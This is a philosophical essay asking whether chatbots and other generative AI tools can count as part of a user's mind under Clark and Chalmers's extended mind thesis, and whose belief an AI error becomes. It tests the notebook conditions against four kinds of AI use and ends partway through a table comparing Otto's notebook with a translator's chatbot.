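# Generative AI and the extended mind: whether an AI tool can be part of a user's mind, and when its errors become the user's beliefs

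## What the extended mind thesis says

The extended mind thesis is the claim that mental states such as beliefs can consist partly of things outside the body. In the standard example, someone relies on a notebook the way most people rely on memory. According to the thesis, an address written in the notebook can then be one of that person's beliefs. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers named the thesis in a 1998 journal article, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. The argument now extends to chatbots and other generative AI tools (systems that compose new text or images on request), which people use to remember, plan and write. These tools do far more than a notebook can, and they also produce errors that nobody wrote into them.

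*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes two claims. The weaker claim, extended cognition, is that processes such as calculating or remembering can run partly outside the body. The stronger one, the extended mind thesis proper, is that states such as beliefs can also lie partly outside it. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2018) drew the same distinction, although the philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that Clark typically drops it in later work. The distinction is useful when discussing chatbots because someone could accept that a writer thinks partly by means of a chatbot while drafting a letter, but deny that anything in the chatbot is something the writer believes.

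### Thinking that runs outside the head

The case for extended cognition starts with three versions of a task in which a person looks at flat shapes on a computer screen and judges whether they would fit into sockets. In the first, the person rotates each shape mentally. In the second, the person can either do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is somewhat faster. In the third, which is science fiction, the person can choose between mental rotation and a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does.

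Clark and Chalmers think the implant is clearly on a par with ordinary mental rotation. The button involves the same computation as the implant, except that it is split between a person and a machine. They ask why rotation by button shouldn't count as cognitive if rotation by implant does. The skull can't be the reason, because the dispute is about whether cognition ends at the skull.

The argument depends heavily on the implant, and it will not persuade a reader who regards the implant as a gadget that happens to sit inside a head. For that reader, Clark added a case in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics. He imagines a Martian whose species naturally has the implant's fast-rotation machinery. Clark says nobody would hesitate to call what the Martian does mental rotation, and the implant does everything the Martian's machinery does.

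The video game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps, has a button that turns the shapes. In 1994 the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio estimated that a quarter turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. They estimated, from a pilot test with three players, that the same turn in the head takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, which Clark and Chalmers round to 1,000. Turning the shape on the screen is therefore about three times as fast. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players rotate shapes more often than they need to in order to place them. Players sometimes do this before a shape has fully come into view, because an early turn exposes its hidden parts 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, which players make to find something out or to save mental effort, and distinguished them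 from pragmatic actions, which simply bring the goal nearer.

In a later paper, *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) recorded 173 games by 59 players, from near-beginners to tournament winners, and counted moves that seemed to have no pragmatic point, such as turning a piece through more positions than it has. On their more lenient counts, these moves became more common as beginners improved and then declined, and the best players made very few. Destefano and colleagues do not doubt that epistemic actions exist, which is all that Clark and Chalmers need. But their data undercut the idea that relying on the screen is a mark of skill. Players may rely on it only until they can do the same work quickly enough in their heads.

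Clark and Chalmers generalized from the rotation cases to a rule that Clark later named the parity principle. Under this rule, a part of the world is part of a person's cognitive process during a task if it functions as a process that we would readily count as cognitive if it happened in the head. To apply the rule, one imagines moving the outside process into the head, with its function unchanged, and asks whether it would count as thinking. A desk lamp fails this test, however much it helps with reading, because what it does would not count as thinking even inside the head. Clark describes the principle as a rule of thumb. It helps set aside a prejudice about location but does not define what makes a process cognitive.

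### Active externalism

Externalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that what happens inside a person's body does not fully determine the person's mind. One form of it, about meaning, was already well known in 1998. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth, identical to ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical. A person on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule double there both say "Water is wet", but they are talking about different substances, so their thoughts differ in content. Tyler Burge made a similar argument from language. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, but his belief is false because arthritis affects only the joints. If he had grown up with the same body and history among people who used the word more broadly, he would have had a different belief, which would have been true.

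Neither Putnam's nor Burge's argument puts any part of the mind outside the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's comparison to sunburn. A red patch counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. In the same way, a thought can owe its content to things outside the body, such as rivers or dictionaries, and still be wholly in the head. Jutronić (2024), in *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists*, uses "what-externalism" for Putnam and Burge's view, which concerns what a person thinks, and "how-externalism" for Clark and Chalmers's view, which concerns the physical machinery by which the person thinks it.

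Clark and Chalmers called their view active externalism. In Putnam's story, the relevant difference lies far back in each speaker's history, and the two doubles behave exactly alike. In the Tetris case, the player and the screen are affecting each other now, and the player would perform worse without the screen, much as if part of the brain had gone. Clark and Chalmers call this a coupled system and argue that it counts as a cognitive system in its own right. They also argue that when a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on the rack to prompt a word, the shuffling is part of the player's thought. Although it could be described as a long series of inputs to the brain and actions by the hands, nobody would describe the same process so laboriously if it ran inside the head.

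Clark and Chalmers take seriously one objection to treating a person and a tool as a coupled cognitive system. People don't carry a pocket calculator everywhere as they do their brains, so perhaps real cognition includes only what a person can always bring to a task. They reply that this objection shows only that the coupling must be reliable. Brains also lose capacities temporarily, when people are asleep or drunk. If a calculator is there whenever its owner needs it, it is as much a part of the owner's basic equipment as anything else. Reliability matters more for beliefs than for cognitive processes, because a belief is something a person continues to have.

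### Otto, Inga and the museum

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous. The belief is occurrent while he is thinking about it. The rest of the time it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. The argument for the extended mind concerns only standing beliefs. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend entirely on what happens inside the head.

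In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They argue that the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga, and that its being outside his body makes no difference to whether he has the belief.

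Clark reports that the most common response to the story is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed the belief that the museum was on 53rd Street after looking it up. He calls this response the "Otto 2-step" and answers it by applying it to Inga. One could say that she believed only that her memory held the address, and formed a belief about the museum after consulting it. Nobody says this, because the extra step explains nothing. Inga just uses her memory, without any particular beliefs about it. If Otto, after years of practice, uses his notebook the same way, the extra step explains nothing in his case either. Clark's answer depends on that condition, because someone who opened the notebook wondering whether the entry was right would have beliefs about the notebook, and the two-step would describe that person well.

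Clark and Chalmers consider the remaining differences between Otto and Inga and find them shallow. Otto's link to his notebook is slower than Inga's link to her memory, but a woman whose brain gave her only a poor connection to her memories would still have beliefs, as long as she could retrieve them without a struggle. Otto has to read his entry, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed across its field of view, and this odd way of recalling them doesn't seem to affect whether it remembers.

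The thesis draws on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what typically causes them and what they cause in turn. The encyclopedia compares this to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it stores and returns data in the right way. A functionalist can therefore readily accept that a belief might be held on paper instead of in brain tissue. This is much harder to accept for some philosophers, who think that believing is fundamentally a readiness to feel conviction. Clark and Chalmers recommend a wider notion of belief, one that covers Otto, because it explains more. They do not claim to be reporting how people ordinarily use the word.

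Clark and Chalmers did not count every book or file a person might consult as part of that person's mind. They named four features of Otto's case that justify counting his notebook, since nicknamed the trust-and-glue conditions. He uses the notebook regularly, can reach it easily and accepts its contents without scrutiny. The fourth, which is disputed, is that he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past.

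### How a chatbot produces an answer

The museum's address is in Otto's notebook before he looks it up, whereas a chatbot's answer usually doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The chatbot uses a language model, a program whose developers have adjusted a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program closely predicts the text in an enormous collection. Given a question, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, selects one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its parameters give it a tendency to produce "53rd Street" after a question about the museum, but they need not contain a stored sentence that gives the address.

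Many chatbots also have access to stores that look more like a notebook. In retrieval, software searches the web or a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Some products also save notes about the user, such as an allergy or an upcoming exam, and add them to the input in later conversations. But the user normally reads new text that the model has written from the passage or note, and that text can differ from its source. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a study of language models with external stores, discusses a model that does not use the store because its parameters already yield an answer. The output can also be wrong when the source material is correct. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) recounts how lawyers for the AI company Anthropic used its chatbot Claude to format legal citations in April 2025. Claude introduced errors,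 which came to light in court.

People commonly call fluent but false AI output "hallucination". Osler's examples include a chatbot that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system, and a New York legal brief that contained invented quotations. Many writers dislike the word because a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for the truth, though that word also borrows from human psychology.

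Why such errors arise is now fairly well understood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by comparing generating statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements. (Two corrections apply, both small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) So whatever is hard to sort is hard to generate correctly. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that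 a model learns almost perfectly, but birthdays follow no pattern, so an answer can be fluent and still false. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

A model could avoid such errors by always replying "I don't know", and developers do train models further to make them more accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, which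 adds to the pressure to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but the proof does not show how often a model errs on the questions people really ask. The same paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Users still have difficulty spotting errors, because an invented date looks exactly like a correct one.

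### Part of the mind, tool or speaker

Suppose a woman asks her chatbot about nearly everything. She asks it where the museum is, reads "51st Street" and sets off. There are at least three ways to describe her.

She may be like Otto, with the chatbot as part of her mind, in which case the error is something like a slip of memory. Clark has encouraged this way of thinking in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which presents building "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources as basic to human nature.

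Alternatively, the chatbot may be a tool that her thinking depends on heavily, while the thinking itself stays inside her. Defenders of the embedded view say the same about notebooks. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the dispute as being over whether bits of the environment are literally parts of the mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats chatbots as tools because people who use a language model well do not accept its output automatically, and it describes such a model as "consulted, not extended". On this reading, the woman has formed a false belief by using a faulty instrument, as she might have by reading a stopped clock.

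Or she may simply have believed what the chatbot told her. A chatbot replies in sentences, responds to what the user has said and can defend its answer, so it is more like an informant than an instrument. Clark's account gives this reading some support, because he explains automatic acceptance by contrasting it with how people treat the opinions of others, which they usually weigh. If the chatbot is a kind of speaker, the woman's error is misplaced trust. But the readings can overlap. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in an unusually interdependent couple, some of one partner's beliefs might be held in the other's mind, and Osler argues that a chatbot can be both an instrument of thought and a "quasi-Other" in the same conversation.

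Some practical questions can be answered without settling this dispute. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company that disrupts a system its users reason with owes them a justification, even if the system is only scaffolding for their thought. The case of the woman on her way to 51st Street is harder to resolve without settling the dispute. Whether she was already wrong before she read the answer, or became wrong by accepting it, depends on whether the tool is part of her mind or scaffolding for it. For her and the many people like her, we therefore need to determine whether the tool qualifies as part of the user's mind and whose mistake it is.

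## Whether AI tools meet the conditions set for Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of how he uses it. The woman who read "51st Street" in a chatbot's answer may use her chatbot in the same way, or she may treat it more like a passer-by giving directions. The trust-and-glue conditions are the natural test, since they are meant to explain why Otto's notebook should count when most books do not.

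### What the conditions require

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Regular use: the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without looking in it when its contents would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves something from the notebook, he accepts it automatically.
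4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubted the past-endorsement condition from the start. They call its status "arguable" because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, neither of which involves conscious acceptance. In a footnote, they also worry that requiring regular use and past endorsement makes a person's history part of what it is to have a belief. One could remove the history and ask only how the person is now disposed to use the notebook, or keep some history provided that present features matter most. When Clark restated the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, he listed three and omitted past endorsement. The choice matters for AI errors because nobody has previously endorsed a mistake that a chatbot has only just composed.

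Clark and Chalmers started from Otto's case, which they found clear, and listed four features that made it clear. They did not mean that every extended belief must have all four, or that having all four is always enough. They think the word "belief" applies less well as a case loses more of these features. Someone who rarely acts without consulting a personal organiser is close to Otto, while someone who sometimes answers "I don't know" without opening it is further away. In between, there may be no fact about whether the person has the belief, or the answer may depend on the standards of whoever is asking. Clark later called the conditions "rough-and-ready". An AI tool that fails one of them may therefore still qualify, depending largely on which one it fails.

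Under Clark's condition of automatic endorsement, the user should accept the information "more-or-less automatically" and treat it as about as trustworthy as something clearly remembered. Clark excludes Google on a mobile phone solely because it fails this condition, though he considers it an excellent candidate otherwise. He also excludes a book in his home library and, except in rare cases, other people.

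*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* gives two reasons why philosophers have treated trust as important. It seems wrong to count something as part of my mind if I don't trust it. A notebook and a memory might also differ in function in how far they are trusted. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that Otto's notebook is vulnerable in a way that memory is not, because Otto could drop it in a puddle or an enemy could write false entries in it. Clark and Chalmers answer this kind of worry by arguing that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility does not deprive her of her beliefs. Sterelny later softened some of his objections.

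In the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers ask whether a person's cognitive state might be spread across the Internet. They expect the Internet to "fail on multiple counts", unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, good with the technology and trusting, but they say that certain files on a person's own computer may qualify. Smartphones have since made such reliance and skill common, which leaves trust as the main obstacle. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the debate, describes trust as one of the more problematic criteria for the view that the web extends the mind. It attributes Clark's unease to users having little control over online content, most of which other people produce. The review also doubts that Clark would rule out every kind of online interaction. A chatbot's answer prompts the same unease, since the user neither wrote it nor knows in advance what it will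 be.

### Four uses of an AI tool

People use the same AI software in very different ways, so a single verdict on AI tools would be a mistake. The table applies each condition to four uses.

| Use | Regular use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off factual question | No | Yes | Depends on the user and the stakes | No, the answer is new |
| Assistant that keeps notes on the user's life | Yes, if the user consults it before acting | Yes, if the software finds the right note | Likely for what the user told it | Yes for what the user told it, no for what the software inferred |
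| Text completion while writing | Yes, for a writer who leaves it on | Yes, suggestions appear unasked | Partial, if the writer takes some and ignores others | Rarely |
| Agent working unsupervised | Possibly | Only for what it reports | No, if the user never sees the information | Only for the instructions |

A one-off question to a chatbot is the easiest case. Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto had consulted a guidebook once, we would be much less likely to credit him with a standing belief about its contents. The woman on her way to 51st Street is different because she asks her chatbot about nearly everything. Each question may be new, but she asks as regularly as Otto consults his notebook. She plausibly meets the conditions of regular use and easy access, and if she never questions the answers, she also meets the condition of automatic endorsement. It is harder to say what she believes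 before the chatbot answers, because, unlike Otto, she has no written entry to look up.

An AI assistant that keeps notes comes closest to Otto's notebook. Suppose a man tells his assistant he is allergic to penicillin. The software saves a note and uses it when he asks about an antibiotic months later. He accepted the information when he gave it, and the software stored it for that reason, so even the condition of past endorsement is met. But the software might also save something he never said, such as a guess that he is a vegetarian, based on the recipes he asks for. Otto's notebook has no entries of that kind. We would have to judge the allergy and the guess separately, even though they are stored together and reach the man in the same way.

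Some people who might use AI tools are in much the same position as Otto. Imperfect Cognitions' *Home as Mind* (2025) considers "AI extenders" in dementia care, using Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo's term for AI-powered devices, wearables, apps and services that augment a person's cognitive abilities. Someone with dementia might readily come to rely on such a tool, as Otto relies on his notebook, but their memory loss could also make it harder to notice when a reminder is wrong.

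The conditions fit text completion badly because they concern stored information that a person believes, and a writer who accepts a suggested phrase may not have formed a belief about anything. The weaker claim, extended cognition, is more relevant because it raises the question of whether the software is part of the process of composing the sentence. What the writer types changes the suggestion, and the suggestion can change what the writer types next, much as a Tetris player and the screen influence each other. Writers differ in how much they would lose without the software.

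The unsupervised agent is the strangest of the four cases. A user might tell an agent to arrange a trip to New York and then go to bed. By morning the agent has compared flights, recorded the museum's opening days, chosen dates and paid. The user has not checked any of this, but has not automatically endorsed it either, because Otto endorses what he retrieves and this user has retrieved nothing. If the agent recorded the wrong opening day, that record explains why the agent booked the wrong flight, but it does not explain anything the user did overnight, as Otto's entry explains why he walked to 53rd Street. Once the user reads the itinerary and acts on it, the case becomes more like the others.

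### The careful-user argument

So far, the verdicts have depended heavily on how readily a person accepts what the tool produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a paper from July 2026, turns this into an argument that language models do not extend the minds of people who use them well. With its steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. A resource is part of a person's mind only if the person automatically endorses what it delivers.
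2. People should not automatically endorse what a language model delivers.
3. Someone who uses a language model well does what they should in this respect, and so does not automatically endorse its output.
4. Therefore, a language model is not part of the mind of someone who uses it well.

The opening premise has some support from Clark, who excluded mobile Google for the same reason, but it is stricter than anything in the 1998 paper. Clark and Chalmers say there that automatic endorsement plays a "crucial role", and also that the notion of belief gradually stops applying as the features of Otto's case disappear. It does not follow that automatic endorsement is strictly necessary.

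*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* supports the claim that people should not automatically endorse the output by citing studies of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In one of these, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked language models to state their confidence and found that the figures clustered between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not the answers were correct. A user of those models could not have told good answers from bad by asking how sure the model was. Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess supports the same conclusion. But the claim covers all output, and neither result shows that every kind of output is equally risky.

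The third premise is only implicit in the paper, and it limits the conclusion to careful users. A careless user who believes whatever the chatbot produces meets the condition that the careful user fails, so the argument leaves open the possibility that chatbots extend careless users' minds. Clark and Chalmers's remark about the Internet has a similar consequence, since they count being "trusting" among the things that could help a user meet the conditions.

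This is odd, but I see no contradiction in it.

If Inga trusted a poor memory, she would still believe what she misremembered. Something can be unreliable and still be part of a person's mind, so the argument gives us no reason to deny that the chatbot is part of the mind of the woman heading for 51st Street. At most, it shows that she shouldn't use the chatbot as she does.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* acknowledges that Clark himself has seen a structural similarity between the extended mind thesis and language models that retrieve information from external stores. In the work it refers to, *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all, so that it could answer questions about his philosophy. They asked whether this system, Digital Andy, was itself extended, with the database in the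 role of the notebook, and concluded that it was not. Their conclusion leaves open whether a chatbot extends its user's mind.

### Checking one's own memory

One reply to the careful-user argument is that people don't automatically endorse their own memories either. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, uses psychological research to argue that biological memory fails most of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for the notebook. The brain stores information because it is relevant, whether or not the person believes it. Forgetting makes much of that information inaccessible at any given moment. When something does come to mind, further processes determine whether the person accepts it. People judge where a memory came from by its level of detail and its relation to other information (source monitoring), and they use the ease with which it comes to mind (fluency) as a cue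 to whether it is accurate. They reject many of the things they retrieve. If the mind included only what a person accepts without these checks, much of Inga's memory would be outside it.

Michaelian therefore tries out more realistic conditions. The person still has constant access to the resource, but only some of the information needs to be available. The person decides whether to accept what comes back, and trusts at least some of it. Information enters the store because it is relevant to the person, who need not have endorsed it in the past. Otto's notebook meets these conditions too. An assistant that saves relevant notes for a user who sometimes questions them would also seem to meet them, and even the guess about vegetarianism would no longer fail merely because the user had never endorsed it. However, Michaelian finds the revised conditions unsatisfactory as well and concludes that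 external memory is not memory, although he thinks the extended mind thesis could survive this conclusion.

The reply weakens the strict "only if" in the argument's opening premise. It has less force against Clark's wording, which compares the notebook with something "retrieved clearly" from memory, because a clear memory has usually passed the monitoring already. The two kinds of checking also differ. Inga's takes a moment, and she seldom notices it. A person who wants to check a chatbot's claim about a museum usually has to consult another source, such as the museum's website. Fluency is little help, since a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. How closely someone's use of a chatbot resembles Inga's use of her memory is a matter of degree. Someone who looks up every answer elsewhere is not using the chatbot as Inga uses her memory, but someone who pauses only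 when an answer seems off is much closer to doing so.

### Trust in a limited domain

A second reply accepts that extension needs automatic endorsement but denies that endorsing AI output is always a mistake. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person might serve as part of another's mind in "specific domains". For example, a waiter at a customer's favourite restaurant could hold the customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. Clark and Chalmers also cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who rarely forgot one, supplied them for him in the lobbies of 36 consecutive championship tournaments. This did not require him to trust her about everything.

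A user might come to trust a chatbot in the same piecemeal way. Suppose a translator has checked a chatbot on the genders of German nouns several hundred times and found it right. She could reasonably stop checking, and might then use it for genders much as she uses her memory, while still verifying its answers about contract law. For German genders, the premise that she should not automatically endorse the output is false, and she meets the condition while remaining a careful user.

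A user may not know where the domain ends. Wooden knew what his wife was good at, but a chatbot answers questions inside and outside its competence in the same window and the same tone, and it is not always good at the tasks a user would expect. For example, Claude introduced the errors that embarrassed Anthropic's lawyers while formatting citations, which looks like clerical work. The translator also trusts a particular system, and her past checks may no longer apply if the developer replaces the underlying model. This reply works best for narrow, repetitive uses in which the user would soon notice a change. It gives much less support to the idea that a general-purpose chatbot as a whole is part of anyone's mind.

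*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* avoids the problem by dropping the requirement of automatic endorsement and treating language models as AI extenders, in Vold and Hernández-Orallo's sense. Unlike notebooks and calculators, extenders can adapt to their users, and the paper associates this with the risks that users' own abilities will weaken, that they will become dependent on the tool, and that someone will manipulate them through it. This may well be a more useful way to study how the tools affect people. But a defender of the embedded view could accept all of it, because a tool can increase a person's abilities, and even weaken them over time, without being part of the person's mind.

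### Maintainability

A tool that people can trust today may give them good reason not to trust it next month, so perhaps the conditions should require continued checking. In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) adds a fourth condition, maintainability, to Clark's shorter list of three: the human must continually reassess whether the outside component still meets the other three, and must drop it from the system if it does not. He argues that AI calls for this because it is active in a way that a notebook is not, and cites research in which music recommendation systems shifted people's preferences although nobody had designed them to. After an initial assessment, a user might later judge such a system by preferences it had helped to form, or might stop assessing it altogether.

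Oliveira concedes that the condition is only "partially new", because he takes it to be tacit in the original account. A reviewer of the paper asked what would happen if the AI did the reassessing. He answers that the AI must depend on the human from before its launch and must have a way to be switched off. He also advises people to put off coupling with such systems until they understand them better.

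Maintainability probably adds nothing to the test for what belongs to a mind, because the existing conditions already apply for as long as the person uses the tool. If Otto's notebook gets wet and the ink runs, he no longer has easy access to the address, so the notebook fails one of the existing conditions. Oliveira is right that without reassessment we might not know whether the conditions still hold, but whether they hold doesn't depend on our knowing.

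Reassessment also conflicts with automatic endorsement, because a user who is always asking whether an assistant deserves trust is not accepting its output automatically. Testing the assistant once a month, instead of checking every answer, might ease the conflict by letting the user rely on it freely between tests. But Inga does not regularly test her memory, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, may struggle to test his notebook. It would be strange to add a condition that might exclude Otto to a list based on his case. Requiring an off switch is also strange, since nobody's biological memory has one.

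Maintainability makes more sense as advice about which tools to make part of one's thinking. That advice applies strongly to AI because a company can change a chatbot overnight without changing anything the user sees, whereas Otto's notebook stays as he left it unless someone interferes.

### Tools that act on their own

Oliveira's worry about control resembles a doubt Chalmers has raised about generative AI. In 2024 Chalmers gave a lecture called "Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?" at the Robophilosophy conference. The one-sentence abstract, on Aarhus University's *David Chalmers* page, describes a discussion of whether, and in what circumstances, large language models and other generative AI systems can extend the human mind. It states no conclusion. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, a brief report of the talk, quotes him as saying that as social AI systems become more agent-like,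 "they will decreasingly extend the mind". Chalmers could make this prediction and still think that some present systems extend the mind.

Chalmers had expressed a similar doubt in an earlier workshop talk. According to Nyholm's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2023), he argued that a technology like ChatGPT might operate too independently to count as an extension of its user's mind. Vold also holds that the more independently a system works, the less sense it makes to call it an extension. She contrasts a fully self-driving car with a phone app that gives recommendations in response to a steady stream of input from its user.

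Nyholm gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. The program could not move the stones itself, so an employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed them. Suppose that this man barely knew the rules and understood none of the moves. At every turn he consulted the program, had its recommendation in front of him and followed it without question. He met the conditions of regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement about as well as anyone could in so short a time. Yet it would be very odd to say that his mind had grown to include the ability to beat Lee Sedol. Nyholm suggests that if we follow Vold and Chalmers, we should deny that the man's mind was extended, and say at most that the program enabled him to behave as if he were a brilliant player.

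A defender of the thesis could object that memory also works independently, since Inga does not supervise the processes in her brain that bring "53rd Street" to mind. Independence therefore needs to mean something more specific than working without supervision. The most promising candidate is a lack of coupling, where coupling is the two-way influence that joins the Tetris player to the screen. The man at the Go board contributed nothing to the choice of moves, and the traveller asleep in bed contributes nothing to the agent's choice of flights beyond the original instruction. Imperfect Cognitions makes the related point that cognitive extenders still need a human user "in the control loop".

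On this reading, how a tool is used matters more than which product it is. A writer who spends an afternoon with a chatbot, rejecting one paragraph, rewriting the next and changing her plan in response to a third, is in a two-way exchange with it. If she then tells the chatbot to finish the report overnight, the exchange stops, and the best reason for counting its work as part of her thinking no longer applies.

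## What a tool adds when it generates instead of storing

Otto's notebook contains what Otto wrote in it, so if he wrote "53rd Street" in March, he will read "53rd Street" in June. A chatbot generates its answer when someone asks, and may give a different one tomorrow. Clark and Chalmers based their case for the extended mind on a tool that stores information, and their argument may not apply to one that generates it.

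### Recall as reconstruction

Human memory doesn't keep information unchanged the way a notebook does, so it may not count against a chatbot that it doesn't either. Heersmink (2014) makes this point about human memory in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, drawing on the philosopher John Sutton. Unlike notes on paper, memories in the brain's neural networks blend and interfere with one another and change as new information comes in. A language model is more like the brain in this respect, because what it learns from one page in training mixes with what it learns from all the others, and it has to rebuild an answer from the mixture.

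This suggests an argument from parity. If a notebook passes the test despite being so unlike memory, a generator, which is more like memory, ought to pass more easily. A chatbot's errors can also be like slips of memory even though nobody entered them. Inga could misremember the museum's address by confusing two trips to New York, and nobody would have entered that error either.

Sharing the brain's method does little to make a tool part of the mind, however, because the parity principle concerns what a process does for a person. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of the mind even though it doesn't work the way the brain does. A language model also draws on different material from Inga's memory, which rebuilds the address from traces of what she has seen and heard. The model rebuilds it from text that strangers wrote. Even if the model were inside her head with its function unchanged,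 using it would be less like remembering than like asking a well-read stranger.

An assistant with saved notes comes closer. When the man with the penicillin allergy asks about an antibiotic, the software starts from something he once told it and composes a new sentence around it. Like ordinary recall, this combines a trace of his own past with some reconstruction. It can also fail as recall does, when a cue doesn't bring up the right trace. Smart and colleagues found such a failure in Digital Andy, a language model they connected to Clark's publications. The system answered correctly about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the software searched the publications paragraph by paragraph. When it searched longer sections, the system did not recognise that Clark had a cat, although the information was in the database. The software searches by comparing numerical summaries of meaning, and a passing mention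 of a cat has little effect on the summary of a long passage.

The parity principle is harder to apply to tools that do things no brain can do. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that the argument from parity fails for these tools because it relies on similarities between inner and outer resources. That conclusion may be too hasty, since Clark's Martian shows that the head in the parity test can be imaginary. But our judgments about imaginary heads are less reliable as the cases get stranger. We can easily say that a Martian who rotates shapes very quickly is performing mental rotation, but it is much less clear what to say about a Martian who finds in its mind a fluent summary of a contract it has never read.

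### Complementarity

Sutton's alternative, the complementarity principle, is that the outside parts of an extended system "need not mimic or replicate the formats, dynamics or functions" of the inner parts, and are useful because they are different. Heersmink gives the example of sketching. People find it difficult to see new forms in a mental image and can hold only limited detail in one, so a designer who sketches the image can notice and work with more. Heersmink adds that there is often little point in building something that only copies what the brain already does.

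Philosophers often call this approach the second wave of work on the extended mind, after a first wave that relied on parity. Richard Menary, another advocate of the approach, emphasizes integration. People learn to use written symbols and other tools, mostly from their culture, and this changes what they can think. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* notes that theorists still disagree about whether a technology becomes part of a mind through its causal role or through the user's bodily manipulation of it. On a view like Menary's, someone who has spent a year learning to steer a chatbot has a stronger claim to an extended mind than someone who first opened it this morning, even if both get the same answer.

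Complementarity suits generative tools well, since people often use them to get wording or ideas they would not have produced themselves. But it does not determine which tools are part of a mind. Heersmink points out that, unlike the parity principle, it does not have an "if this, then that" structure. It does not imply that whatever complements the brain is part of the mind, which would be absurd, because a desk lamp complements the eyes. Complementarity therefore removes the objection that a chatbot is too unlike a brain to be part of a mind, but gives no positive reason to count it as one.

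### Scoring a translator's chatbot

Heersmink proposed eight dimensions for describing how closely a person and a tool work together, building partly on those outlined in Sutton's *Distributed cognition* (2008). Each dimension describes the relation between user and tool, so the same compass can score high for a sailor and low for a tourist.

Suppose the translator who stopped checking her chatbot on German genders now drafts all her translations with it, and it keeps a glossary of her preferred terms. The table gives rough scores for her and for Otto.

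| Dimension | What it measures | Otto and his notebook | The translator and her chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information moves one way, out and back, or in cycles that build on each other | Out and back | Cycles |
| Reliability | Whether the user can get at the information when needed | High | High at her desk, none without a connection |
| Durability | How long and how often the two work together | Permanent | Daily, but the developer may replace the model |
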